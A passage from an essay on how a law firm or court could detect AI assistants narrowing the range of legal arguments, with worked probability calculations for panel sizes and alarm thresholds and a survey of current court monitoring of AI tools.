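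A single round of measurement may not show how quickly the range of arguments is shrinking. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates research communities that are identical except for access to a shared AI adviser, and adds up each community's diversity over time until its members converge. A firm could similarly plot its scores from each round over time. The plot could distinguish a team that lost its variety in six months from one that took three years to reach the same low score.

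Graders who don't know which answers involved AI should score quality separately, so that the firm can tell whether a narrower range of answers means fewer good arguments or fewer mistakes. The Conversation reports that Kahneman defines noise as variability "where you don't want it", as when two insurance underwriters with the same information set different premiums. The panel includes both contested questions, where variety is wanted, and settled ones, where it isn't, so the firm can measure the two kinds of variety separately.

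Finally, before the rollout, the firm should write down what result will prompt it to act and what it will do. Otherwise managers who like the assistant can explain away any result. The firm might delay the next team's access, give lawyers different readings to start from, or require an unaided first draft on contested questions.

### How many memos it takes

The size of the panel determines which losses a firm can see. If a share p of professionals hold a reading, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent memos is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a reading that 5% hold, sixty memos are enough to find it 95% of the time:

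1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 1 − 0.046 = 95%

If its share falls to 1%, it still appears almost half the time:

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 1 − 0.547 = 45%

The absence of a single reading from a sample of memos is weak evidence that it has become less common. Suppose a firm thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a particular reading has fallen from 5% of memos to 1%. If the reading is missing from sixty memos, that chance rises only to 57%. A firm that watches twenty such readings has a 61% chance of finding at least one missing from sixty memos even if all twenty are still at 5%.

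Counting the missing readings across all twenty works much better. The twenty might be two rare readings for each of ten questions, with sixty answers per question. The expected number missing is 20 × 0.046 = 0.9 if each reading keeps its 5% share of answers, and 20 × 0.547 = 10.9 if each falls to 1%. The firm could set its alarm at four missing readings.

| Share who hold each reading | Chance that one reading appears | Average missing out of 20 | Chance of an alarm |
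|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 95% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 3% | 84% | 3.2 | 40% |
| 1% | 45% | 10.9 | over 99.9% |

The alarm would almost certainly detect a collapse but would miss a fall to 3% more often than not. With a 1% rate of false alarms, a firm that tested every quarter for three years would have about a 14% chance of at least one. It could respond to a first alarm by collecting sixty new answers per question, and act only if the second set confirms the result.

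These figures assume that each reading appears independently of the others. If they don't, the average number missing stays the same but the number varies more from sample to sample. Suppose the twenty readings form four groups of five, and lawyers who hold one reading in a group hold all five, perhaps because they always argue from a policy's purpose. The five readings in a group are then always missing together, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.954⁴ = 17%, compared with 1% for independent readings. The firm can estimate how readings group together by checking which ones the same people tend to hold in the baseline, then raise its threshold.

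Lawyers who influence one another can also cause false alarms. If the sixty lawyers work in thirty pairs and each pair always agrees, the firm has only thirty independent answers. A reading with a 5% share is then missing 21% of the time, so on average about 4.3 of the twenty readings are missing even when nothing has changed. An alarm set at four missing readings would go off about 65% of the time. Having people answer alone and at the same time reduces this influence, but colleagues who trained together will still think somewhat alike.

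The way the firm compiles its list can also produce a false alarm. Suppose twenty readings each have a true share of 1%. About nine will appear in the baseline's sixty memos and go on the list. About five of those nine will be missing from the next sixty memos, though nobody has changed their mind. About five of the eleven absent from the baseline will probably appear for the first time. A firm should therefore count the readings it gains as well as those it loses, and compare assisted answers with unaided answers from the same round.

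To have a 95% chance of finding a reading at least once, a firm needs about 3/p memos, where p is the share of lawyers who hold that reading. That is 60 memos for a reading held by 5% of lawyers and 300 for one held by 1%. A firm of forty lawyers can reliably track only readings that at least 7% of them hold. If each lawyer answers half the questions with the assistant and half without it, the firm needs 120 lawyers to collect sixty answers of each kind per question. Small firms would have to pool their panels, perhaps through a bar association. They could also ask each lawyer for one page that states a reading, its reasons and its authorities, though a short answer may leave out the qualifications in which rare arguments often appear.

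### What institutions monitor now

Researchers have tried most parts of this design separately. They have given identical questions to experts and models, measured how widely judges disagree, extracted arguments from essays and used a delayed rollout to estimate a tool's effect. Nobody appears to have combined these methods to follow a profession's arguments over time. The order of the signals, the alarm threshold and the hope that an early warning leaves time to recover therefore rest on inference. A firm could find that its panel has stopped giving rare readings and never see any effect on the cases it wins or the law that courts make.

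There also appears to be no public record of a court, law firm or research funder monitoring its range of arguments in this way, though some may do so privately. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) mapped 45 AI tools in use or development in the British justice system and found public evaluations for only a small minority. Those evaluations relied mostly on staff reports of time saved and satisfaction. Few studies followed a tool over time, even though vendors often change the underlying model. Sargeant recommends clear baselines for measuring efficiency. A court collecting such a baseline could add a panel of contested questions at the same time.

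CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from a Council of Europe body, cover part of the process for European courts. They recommend phased pilots, comparisons of efficiency with and without AI, checks for biased decisions and a way to return to earlier systems. They also warn that judges who trust AI summaries too much may stop consulting the original case law. But they list more consistent decisions among the improvements courts should expect from AI, so a court could record it as a success if its judges all stopped considering the same reading of the law.

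The Council of Europe also publishes an annual report on the AI tools that European courts use, which could be a good place to publish results from a shared panel. Some courts have little time left to collect a baseline. Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025, so unaided answers collected there now would come partly from people who have used it for up to twenty months.
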